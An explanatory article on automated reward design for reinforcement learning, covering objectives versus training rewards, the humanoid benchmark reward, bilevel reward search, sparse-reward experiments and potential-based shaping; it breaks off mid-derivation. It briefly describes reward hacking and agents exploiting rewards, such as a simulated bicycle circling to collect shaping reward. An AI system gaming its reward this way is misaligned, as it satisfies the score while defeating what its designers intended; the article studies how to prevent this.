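# Automated reward design for reinforcement learning

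## Task objectives, training rewards and the search for a better reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers have used it to play Go, cool data centres and make simulated robots walk. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and the right rule is seldom obvious outside games with a built-in score. Automated reward design gives part of this work to another program, which proposes reward rules, trains an agent on each, and keeps the rule whose agent does best on a separate measure of success.

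### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each discrete time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward $r_t$. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. For a robot, the state might be its joint positions and velocities, and an action might be the torques at its motors.

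A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it assigns a probability to each action. In most of the robotics work the policy is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's parameters. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less, is its return:

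$$\text{return}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Because the return adds up rewards over time, an action with a small immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later.

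### What people want and what the agent receives

Suppose the task is to make a simulated humanoid travel as far as possible. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to separate two quantities that are easy to run together. The task objective $G(\tau)$ is a score for a whole trajectory, here the distance the humanoid covered. The training reward $R(s, a)$ is the number the agent receives at each single step. Averaging $G$ over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the quality of the policy,

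$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[G(\tau)],$$

and so puts policies in an order that a person can understand and check. $R$ has a different job, which is to tell the learning algorithm, often and early, whether it is getting anywhere.

Names for the task objective vary from paper to paper. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call it the true task performance metric and write it as $M$. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, borrowed the word "fitness" from biology. An animal cannot observe how many descendants it will leave, so it cannot use reproductive success as a learning signal. Animals instead evolved hunger, pain and a liking for certain tastes, which they can feel at once and which tended to track reproductive success in their ancestors' environments.

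In principle, $G$ can sometimes be used directly as the reward. If the humanoid's reward at each step is the distance it has just moved forward, the undiscounted sum of those rewards is exactly the distance travelled. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives two other examples. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal sums to the negative of the time taken, and a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise has an expected sum equal to the probability of winning. Booth and colleagues point out that not every objective can be split into rewards that depend only on the current step.

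Faust and colleagues see two difficulties with training an agent directly on the task objective. The agent has to explore until it happens to reach the goal or improve the score, which can take prohibitively long for a body with many joints. It might also learn to move forward in a way nobody wants, such as a humanoid running with its arms flailing, or rolling.

Exploration is hardest with a sparse reward, which is zero or constant except on success. For example, a humanoid learning to get up from the floor might receive a reward of 1 for standing at full height and 0 for anything less. A policy that gets it onto one knee receives the same reward as one that leaves it flat on its back, so the reward gives the algorithm no basis for building on the first. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps, for instance in proportion to the height of the torso. Adding such terms to guide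 learning is called reward shaping. One form, potential-based shaping, provably preserves the optimal policies, but an improvised extra term has no such guarantee and may change which behaviour is best. Knox generally advises against shaping ("Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them"), but engineers often use it when a robot fails to learn to walk.

### Tuning a reward by hand

Engineers revise the reward in a loop. An engineer training a humanoid to run might begin by rewarding only forward movement, then train a policy and watch a video of the result. If the humanoid throws itself forward and falls, the engineer adds a bonus for every time step on which the torso stays up, and trains again. Now the humanoid may stand still, because the bonus is worth more than anything it could earn by risking a stride, so the engineer lowers the bonus or raises the weight on speed. If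 the third policy runs but thrashes about, the engineer adds a penalty for energy use, but too high a penalty leaves the humanoid hardly moving. Every change requires another training run. The engineer stops when training works reliably and the behaviour looks acceptable.

Knox describes the procedure in four steps: design a candidate problem, including its reward; choose a learning algorithm; learn a policy; and, if the policy is not right, revise the problem, especially the reward, and repeat. The second step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the engineer judges every candidate reward using one algorithm with one group of settings in one environment. Booth and colleagues call this combination the learning context. The reward that results has been shown to work only in that context.

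The standard humanoid benchmark has a reward of just this composite kind. It comes from Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, and the documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, gives the formula in full. The figure has 17 motorised joints, and 348 numbers describe its state. Leaving aside a cap on the last term, the reward at each step is

$$R = 5 \cdot [\text{upright}] + 1.25\, v - 0.1\, \lVert a \rVert^2 - 0.0000005\, \lVert F \rVert^2$$

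The first term gives 5 for staying alive, which means keeping the centre of the torso between 1 and 2 metres off the ground; outside that range the episode ends. The second rewards forward speed $v$, in metres per second. The third is a control penalty, which grows with the square of the torques $a$, and the fourth is an impact penalty, which grows with the square of the contact forces $F$ on the body. The terms differ greatly in size. With all 17 motors at their limit, the control penalty is about 0.27 a step, and the humanoid would have to move at 4 metres per second for the speed term to match the 5 for staying alive.

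These weights determine trade-offs that "travel far" leaves unspecified, and they can favour behaviour that the objective would not. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds each. The table shows the standard reward for three idealised constant-speed trajectories, ignoring the two cost terms.

| Trajectory | Distance | Return, no discounting | Return, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
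| Stand still for 1,000 steps | 0 m | 5,000 | 500 |
| Run at 3 m/s, fall after 100 steps | 4.5 m | 875 | 555 |
| Walk at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 15 m | 6,250 | 625 |

The run that ends in a fall covers more distance than standing still. Its undiscounted return is much lower, but its return is higher with a discount factor of 0.99, because the agent then gives little weight to the many alive bonuses it misses by falling. The steady walk ranks first in every column, so the disagreement between the measures does not harm an algorithm that finds it. An algorithm that has so far found only the other two will move towards one or the other depending on the discount factor, which most people would not consider part of the reward.

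The alive bonus keeps the humanoid on its feet only because a fall ends the episode. The bonus is a constant, and Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged when all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Here, falling makes the trajectory shorter. If the bonus were −5 instead of 5, then at any speed below 4 metres per second the agent would do best to fall over as soon as possible.

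Combining several aims into one weighted reward also obscures the fact that they are separate. A variant of the benchmark, the Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid*, reports forward speed and control cost as two numbers for the user to combine; weights of 1.25 and 0.1 reproduce the usual reward. For people building their own robot models, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* guide recommends tuning the control-cost weight by hand, starting at 0 and raising it as needed.

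A reward with four terms is fairly short. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar mixture of survival, forward movement and control cost for a simpler two-legged walker. However, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that rewards for humanoid robots have often had 20 terms or more, and argues for a shorter list partly because it is easier to tune. The reward in *FORGE* (2026), another paper on humanoid movement, still has separate groups of terms for following the commanded velocity, the timing of each foot's contact with the ground, the spatial form of the gait, and regularisation. Testing every combination of five values for each of four weights takes 625 training runs. With 20 weights it takes about 95 trillion, so engineers rely mostly on their sense of which change to make next.

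### Two nested problems

The engineer in this loop is solving two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parts of the reward, for example the four weights above, and $R_\theta$ for the reward they define. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R_\theta(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R_\theta(s_1, a_1) + \ldots + \gamma^T R_\theta(s_T, a_T)\big]$$

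The outer problem is to choose the $\theta$ whose trained policy does best on the task objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[G(\tau)]$$

The agent trains on $R_\theta$ alone. The objective $G$ does not appear in the first line and is used only afterwards, to compare finished policies. Reward search automates the outer line. Faust and colleagues did this with a system named AutoRL, and more recent papers use the same two-level form. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), the inner policy must also respect safety or resource limits while the outer level adjusts the reward.

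The formulas simplify what happens in practice in two ways. First, several policies may tie for the highest return under $R_\theta$ but differ on $G$, in which case $\theta$ has no single score. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by requiring that the best policy be unique or that all the tied policies score alike, or else by adding a rule for choosing among them. Second, and more importantly, no algorithm finds the exact maximum in the first line for a humanoid. It returns whatever policy it has reached when training stops, and the outer loop scores that policy. A reward can therefore win because it suits the algorithm, or because it gives quick progress within the time allowed, even if a different reward has the better optimal policy. This may not matter to someone who only wants a robot that walks, but it means that the search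 finds a reward that is good in one learning context and may not be good in others.

The outer loop needs only one score per trained policy. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a setting where the designer can learn a policy's total score in certain test environments but is not allowed to see what it did there, as when a client will not expose a private network. Each score requires a training run, so the method saves some computing time by starting each run from the best policy of the previous round instead of from scratch. The final policy has therefore learned from a series of rewards, which makes it harder to tell how much the last one contributed.

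Evolutionary search is a common way to run the outer loop. A candidate is one setting of $\theta$, such as one list of four weights, and a population is the group of candidates being tested. The program trains an agent on each candidate and measures the resulting policies on $G$. Selection keeps the candidates with the best scores. Mutation then makes new candidates by changing the survivors slightly at random, for example by raising the speed weight by a tenth and cutting the impact weight by a fifth, and the cycle repeats with the new population. The method needs no formula for how $G$ changes with the weights, and the agents in a population can train in parallel. Some versions, including that of Usaratniwart and colleagues, draw each new population from a probability distribution and shift the distribution towards the candidates that did well.

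People still make many of the decisions in automated reward design. They choose the objective, and the search will optimise distance alone as readily as distance without injury to the robot. They also choose the terms that make up the reward. If no term measures the arms' movement separately from the rest of the body, no choice of weights can penalise flailing arms specifically. Other decisions are built into the environment. In the standard humanoid task, an episode ends when the torso drops below 1 metre, and this rule, rather than any reward weight, prevents the figure from covering a long distance by rolling. People set the compute budget too, which determines how many candidate rewards the search can try and how long it can train with each one. Short training runs favour rewards that produce early progress over those whose benefits appear later.

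### What each kind of evidence can establish

The simplest test is to train one agent on the stated objective and another on a more detailed reward, then compare them. This can reveal a gap for a particular task and algorithm, but a gap doesn't prove that the objective is unlearnable, since more training or better exploration might close it.

A theorem about reward shaping covers every environment that meets its assumptions, but it generally concerns optimal policies. A shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged may still be useless during training, or even hinder it. In very small simulated worlds, researchers can train on every reward in a finite set and find the best one, but it is unclear how much of this carries over to a body with 17 motors. Watching experts design rewards reveals the mistakes people make, though usually on a toy task and under a time limit that real projects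 do not have.

The evidence for the larger searches, over reward weights or over reward code written by language models, consists mostly of benchmark comparisons. These can show that a search beat a given hand-made reward on a given objective. The strength of that result depends on whether the rival method had as much computing time and whether the winning score comes from fresh runs, since the highest of a thousand noisy scores is partly luck.

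All such comparisons use $G$ as the standard, so they cannot reveal that $G$ itself is wrong. Detecting that requires looking for reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well but that the designers reject. A single documented case proves that reward hacking can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires a systematic count.

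## Experiments that train directly on the stated objective

If a reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an agent can earn it only by doing the task as stated. But many agents trained on such a reward learn nothing. This failure has several separate causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Why a correct reward can be hard to learn from

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence succeeds. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. If only success is rewarded, every return is 0 until then, so the returns don't distinguish better choices from worse ones. Suppose instead that the agent receives 1 after each correct choice, and a wrong choice ends the episode. Since there are only two options, each failure reveals the correct choice at that step, and the agent fails at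 most 20 times before it succeeds. The optimal policy is the same under both rewards. With a 21st choice, random search would take twice as many episodes on average, while the maximum number of failures under the second reward would rise by one.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a very similar experiment. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a randomly chosen target. DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, solved the task only up to 13 bits. Above 40 bits, the researchers argue, a standard algorithm will never receive any reward other than −1. Rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states would not help, because there are too many of them. A dense reward based on the number of wrong bits makes this toy problem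 easy to solve.

A success-only reward also ignores partial progress, such as that of a humanoid getting up from the floor. In Humanoid Standup, the version of this task that Faust and colleagues used, success means reaching a height of about 1.4 metres. Few of their agents got there. Many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A success-only reward would give all of them zero. These agents trained on dense rewards with various weights, so the plateaus are not evidence of how an agent would behave if trained on the sparse reward. Faust and colleagues ranked their candidate rewards by height instead of success so that the outer loop could take partial progress into account.

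A binary reward also gives a run that barely succeeds the same score as an efficient one. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) trained a robot-control model that had already learned from demonstrations, and found that training with a binary reward did not converge reliably. A reward that also accounted for progress gave faster learning and higher final success on every task.

Next comes the problem of credit. By the time a humanoid finishes a 1,000-step episode, its policy has issued 17,000 torque commands, one per motor per step. If a single reward arrives at the end, the algorithm has to work out which of those commands mattered, and it can do so only by comparing many successes with many failures. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, automate the comparison. They train a classifier to tell the steps of successful episodes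 from those of failed ones, and use it to build a dense reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is the original success reward, $w_h^+$ and $w_h^-$ are the estimated frequencies of a state and action at step $h$ in past successes and past failures, $\lambda$ is a weight, and the clip keeps the bonus within fixed limits. The policy receives a bonus for actions typical of past successes and a penalty for those typical of failures. Pretrained robot policies fine-tuned this way learned roughly twice as fast as with the sparse reward alone. The method needs some successes to compare with the failures, so it would not shorten the wait for the first success in the 20-choice task.

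More training will eventually overcome rare success and delayed credit, but it will not stop a humanoid from flailing or rolling if the objective is distance alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw a harmless case of the same problem when they trained a robot arm to move a box to a target. The goal specified only the box's position, and the arm learned to both push and roll it. The researchers had locked the gripper's fingers to prevent grasping, so they too were controlling how the arm succeeded, but through its body rather than the reward.

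### Sparse rewards against hand-written ones

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that write reward code, directly compares sparse and human-written dense rewards on six tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator. In the "Sparse" condition, the agent receives a signal only when it completes the task, while in the "Human" condition it receives the dense reward written by the environment's designers. All agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, at its default settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs on each task's own metric, where higher is better.

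| Task | What the robot must do | Sparse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Move forward fast on four legs | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 6.33 ± 0.32 |
| Anymal | Follow velocity commands on four legs | −1.96 ± 0.27 | −0.02 ± 0.00 |
| Quadcopter | Fly to a point and hover | −0.34 ± 0.24 | −0.09 ± 0.01 |
| AllegroHand | Turn an object to a target pose | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 11.37 ± 0.89 |
| FrankaCabinet | Open a drawer | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
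| ShadowHand | Turn an object to a target pose | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 6.94 ± 1.34 |

The gap is clearest for the two robot hands. A hand with 16 or more joints will seldom turn an object to the right pose by accident, so an agent with a sparse reward has almost nothing to learn from. The result for Ant is harder to interpret because its metric is forward speed, and running is never obviously complete. Anymal has the same problem because it has to keep following commands. On Quadcopter, the gap is about as large as the spread between the sparse runs. The human reward also did poorly on the drawer task, where the best reward that the language models found scored 1.00.

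The comparison probably favours the human rewards somewhat, because PPO's default settings come from the same code repositories as those rewards. A different algorithm, or settings chosen for sparse rewards, might have narrowed the gap.

*Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) tests the effect of removing helpful design choices, including the dense reward, from IsaacGym tasks. It trains each policy with one choice removed, then tests it in an environment with none of them. With a sparse reward, AllegroHand fell from 38,777 to 0 and Anymal from −45 to −2,789, but Humanoid fell only from 7,554 to 5,237. Humanoid's score dropped much further under other changes, to 705 when episodes no longer ended after a fall, to 67 when the policy's outputs went to the motors as unscaled torques, and to 0 when the policy received the simulator's raw state instead of selected measurements. AllegroHand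 also scored 0, with its dense reward intact, when every episode began from the same state. So when an agent fails under a sparse reward, some of the difficulty may lie in what it observes or where it starts.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* that a sparse reward produced better final policies than one based on distance. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to bring its fingertip to a target, with 30 runs for each reward. The "guiding" reward was the negative of the distance to the target, or 1 inside it. The sparse "minimum-time" reward was −1 at every step until the fingertip came to rest on the target. Agents learned faster and more steadily with the guiding reward, but the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard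 one. On the hard version, they also earned more of the guiding reward than the policies trained on it.

The rules for ending an episode may partly explain this. Minimum-time episodes ended only when the arm had nearly stopped on the target, while guiding-reward episodes always ran for 1,000 steps. A two-joint arm can also hit a target by chance, which a robot hand turning an object rarely does. Still, the experiment illustrates the risk of short training runs, because a reward search that used them would probably have picked the guiding reward.

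### How a hint reduces exploration

These experiments compare particular rewards on particular robots, while *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally how much a good hint can reduce exploration. It considers an environment with finitely many states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, and episodes of $H$ steps. The hint is a function $\tilde V$ that estimates each state's true value $V^*$, the highest total reward an agent can expect from that state.

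The theorem has three assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each state can occur at only one time step, which is easy to arrange by including the time in the state. The demanding assumption is that the guess is never too low by more than a factor $\beta \geq 1$:

$$V^*_h(s) \leq \beta\, \tilde V_h(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and step } h$$

Their algorithm builds on UCBVI, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, so the agent is encouraged to try actions it has rarely taken. Without further information, even good methods of this kind may have to visit every state at least once. Gupta and colleagues use the hint to scale the bonus and to cap the estimated value of each state at $\beta \tilde V$. If an action cannot lead to anything as good as the best alternative under this cap, the agent soon stops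 trying it, and therefore stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

The result is a bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses over $T$ episodes by not acting optimally from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$, the bound is

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim H \beta \tilde V^{\max} \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{remain}}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,T}$$

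where $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the largest value of the hint and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the hint cannot rule out. Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per episode proportional to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{remain}}|/T}$. Under this bound, a hint that rules out half the states also halves the number of episodes needed for a given average loss. The 20-choice task, drawn as a tree, has 2,097,151 states. A hint good enough to rule out the wrong branch at every fork would leave 21.

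In simulated mazes, the benefit depended on how much of the maze the hint ruled out. It was large when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, since the hint made half the maze irrelevant, and smaller when the agent started at the opposite end from the goal. Hints that were off by a factor of up to 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

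This setting differs greatly from designing a humanoid reward by hand. Gupta and colleagues made their hints by distorting the true values, which an engineer does not know. Their algorithm also uses the hint to direct exploration, whereas an engineer usually adds a term to the reward and leaves the algorithm alone. If a hint violates the assumption by rating the only good route too low, the cap may rule out that route. The theorem makes it plausible that shaping can greatly reduce exploration, but it does not establish whether a bonus for torso height is a good enough hint.

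### When a sparse reward is enough

A sparse reward can work well if the agent already succeeds occasionally. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy hit the target in 20,000 steps, and found that this count predicted whether learning would succeed. They judged 10 hits sufficient. At that rate, the 100,000 most recent steps that the algorithm keeps in memory contain about 50 hits. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 of these steps, so about one batch in eight includes a hit. The researchers could raise the count without changing the reward, by changing how long the agent tried before it started again from a new position. Using this rule of thumb, they trained four kinds of real robot from camera images in two to three hours, with a reward of −1 per step.

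*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) made a similar forecast for small language models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so a group can teach the model to switch tools only if the model switches and wins in at least one attempt. Before training, the researchers calculated how many such groups to expect in each run. Across 400 runs, the model had a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. The number of groups needed varied with the learning rate and model size.

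When switching was too rare, training reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key still won most games and the reward reinforced it. More training could reverse this. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch on the original training budget, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much. Whether switching is too rare to learn therefore depends partly on how much computing time is available.

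The starting success rate also mattered in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where a model solves puzzles by generating video. With a success-only reward, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. The same reward gave little useful signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where the model started near zero. Even a model that starts well can train unreliably on a binary reward, as the robot-control model in *Where Success Breaks* did after learning from demonstrations.

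If the agent never succeeds, the designer can give it easier tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), adding easier examples got a language model to learn when the other methods tested had failed. Faust and colleagues point out that robot navigation naturally includes easy cases, because some goals are close by with nothing in the way. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train a robot arm to lift a box to a point in the air, so they started half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table.

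Hindsight experience replay turns failures into successes for a different goal. Suppose a robot arm should push a box to point A but leaves it at point B. The algorithm stores the episode twice, once as a failure to reach A and once as if B had been the goal. This is legitimate because the choice of goal affects what the agent does but not how the box responds. The policy takes the goal as an input, so practice at reaching B can help it reach A later. With this method, DQN solved a bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. In the robot-arm experiments, the method worked better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones.

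Relabelling requires a binary reward for each goal and a known rule that gives the goal achieved in any state, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) sets out. Such a rule is simple to write for the position of a box but less so for "run gracefully". The substitute goal also has to be informative. If the arm never touches the box, the substitute goal is wherever the box already was, and the agent learns nothing about moving it. Romio and da Silva (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, address this problem by creating two sets of substitute goals. Their agents succeeded in up to 90% of attempts at manipulation tasks, compared with less than 11% with ordinary relabelling in the same system.

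A curriculum sets intermediate goals in advance instead of relabelling afterwards. In *DISCOVER* (2025), an algorithm that chose its own intermediate goals solved long tasks with sparse rewards. The curiosity and reward-shaping methods it was compared with never reached the target within the allowed number of episodes, even on simpler versions of the tasks.

An explicit curriculum is not always necessary. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an algorithm that reaches distant goals with no external reward and no intermediate targets. They found that it maximises an implicit reward, which comes from its learned representation of the states, so no engineer had to write the signal that guides the agent along the way. As the representation changes, this reward first favours exploring and then, once the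 agent has reached the goal, returning to it.

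## Proofs about which added rewards are safe

A dense reward can make a task far easier to learn, but its extra terms can change which policy is optimal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing half of the task. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, two measures of how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

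A beginner falls constantly, so it gets plenty of feedback about balance, but it may never reach a distant goal. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, and did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and that "such behavior was actually rewarded". The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest. This reward was invalid, meaning that its optimal policy does not perform the intended task. Experts who write rewards by hand still produce invalid rewards.

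A small example shows how the loop wins. Suppose the goal is five steps away, and reaching it pays 1 and ends the episode. Each step closer pays an extra 0.1, a step back pays nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. Going straight to the goal earns

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4) + 0.99^4 \approx 0.49 + 0.96 = 1.45$$

An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects 0.1 on every second step:

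$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \ldots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

Raising the goal's reward to 10 would make going straight worth about 10.10. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the loop would be worth about 50, so the agent would again do better by never reaching the goal.

### A bonus that cancels along every route

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem in any environment. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

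$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a much higher potential and a penalty for moving back. The theorem is that adding $F$ does not change the set of optimal policies, for any potential and any way the environment responds to actions.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along a trajectory, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \ldots = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

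The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer makes this term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy does not affect the starting state. The expected return of every policy from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen points out that a policy close to optimal under the shaped reward is therefore equally close under the original one.

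In the five-step example, let the potential be −0.1 times the number of steps to the goal, so it is −0.5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns $0.99 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 = 0.104$, and the step back earns −0.095. The table compares the returns for four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Plus 0.1 per step closer | Plus potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
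| Step forward and back once, then go straight | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0.50 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each value in the last column is 0.50 higher than in the first. Under the simple bonus, even one detour earns more than going straight. The potential-based bonus gives some reward for looping, and 0.005 per step for standing still. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can earn a positive bonus, but the discounted total is the same for every policy, so no policy gains by looping.

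### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment with its states, actions and rewards. If a bonus adds more total reward along one route than along another with the same start and end, there is some task in which the second route is slightly better without the bonus but the first is better with it.

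Bonuses that are not potential-based can still be safe in particular tasks. The simple bonus of 0.1 was harmless when the reward for reaching the goal was 10 and the discount factor was 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, which include more than potential-based shaping. Designers need to know a good deal about the task's dynamics and rewards to use the others, but potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

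### How an episode ends

The potential must be zero at final states, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a dead end lies one step from the start and ends the episode with no task reward. If the designer gives it a potential of 1 instead of zero, stopping there earns a discounted 0.99, while reaching the goal earns 0.96. Both totals also include the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't change their order, so the dead end becomes optimal.

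The alive bonus in the standard humanoid reward breaks this condition, and it has to, because it works by changing which policy is optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 5 per step corresponds to a potential of −500. If the designer then set the potential of a fallen humanoid to zero, as the theorem requires, the humanoid would receive 500 for falling, the same as the discounted total of the bonuses for standing for ever. The bonus would then give it no reason to stay up.

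Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential because the agent has not reached a true end state. This leaves an extra term in the return, which is at most about 4% of the largest potential with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. Setting the potential to zero can also cause problems. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid tasks, the potentials were large and negative, so agents earned a large bonus when time ran out, and some kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

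Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. If the task rewards only reaching the goal, every episode that ends elsewhere gets the same total reward, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore uses non-zero final potentials to try to speed up learning, but this loses the guarantee.

### Shaping as a first guess

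Many algorithms learn Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different initial Q-values.

Wiewiora compares two agents that store their Q-values in a table. The first starts with every value at zero and receives the shaping bonus. The second receives no bonus, but its value for each action in state $s$ starts at $\Phi(s)$. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards a new target. For the first agent, the gap between target and estimate is

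$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The second agent's estimates are $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, so its gap is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\right] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

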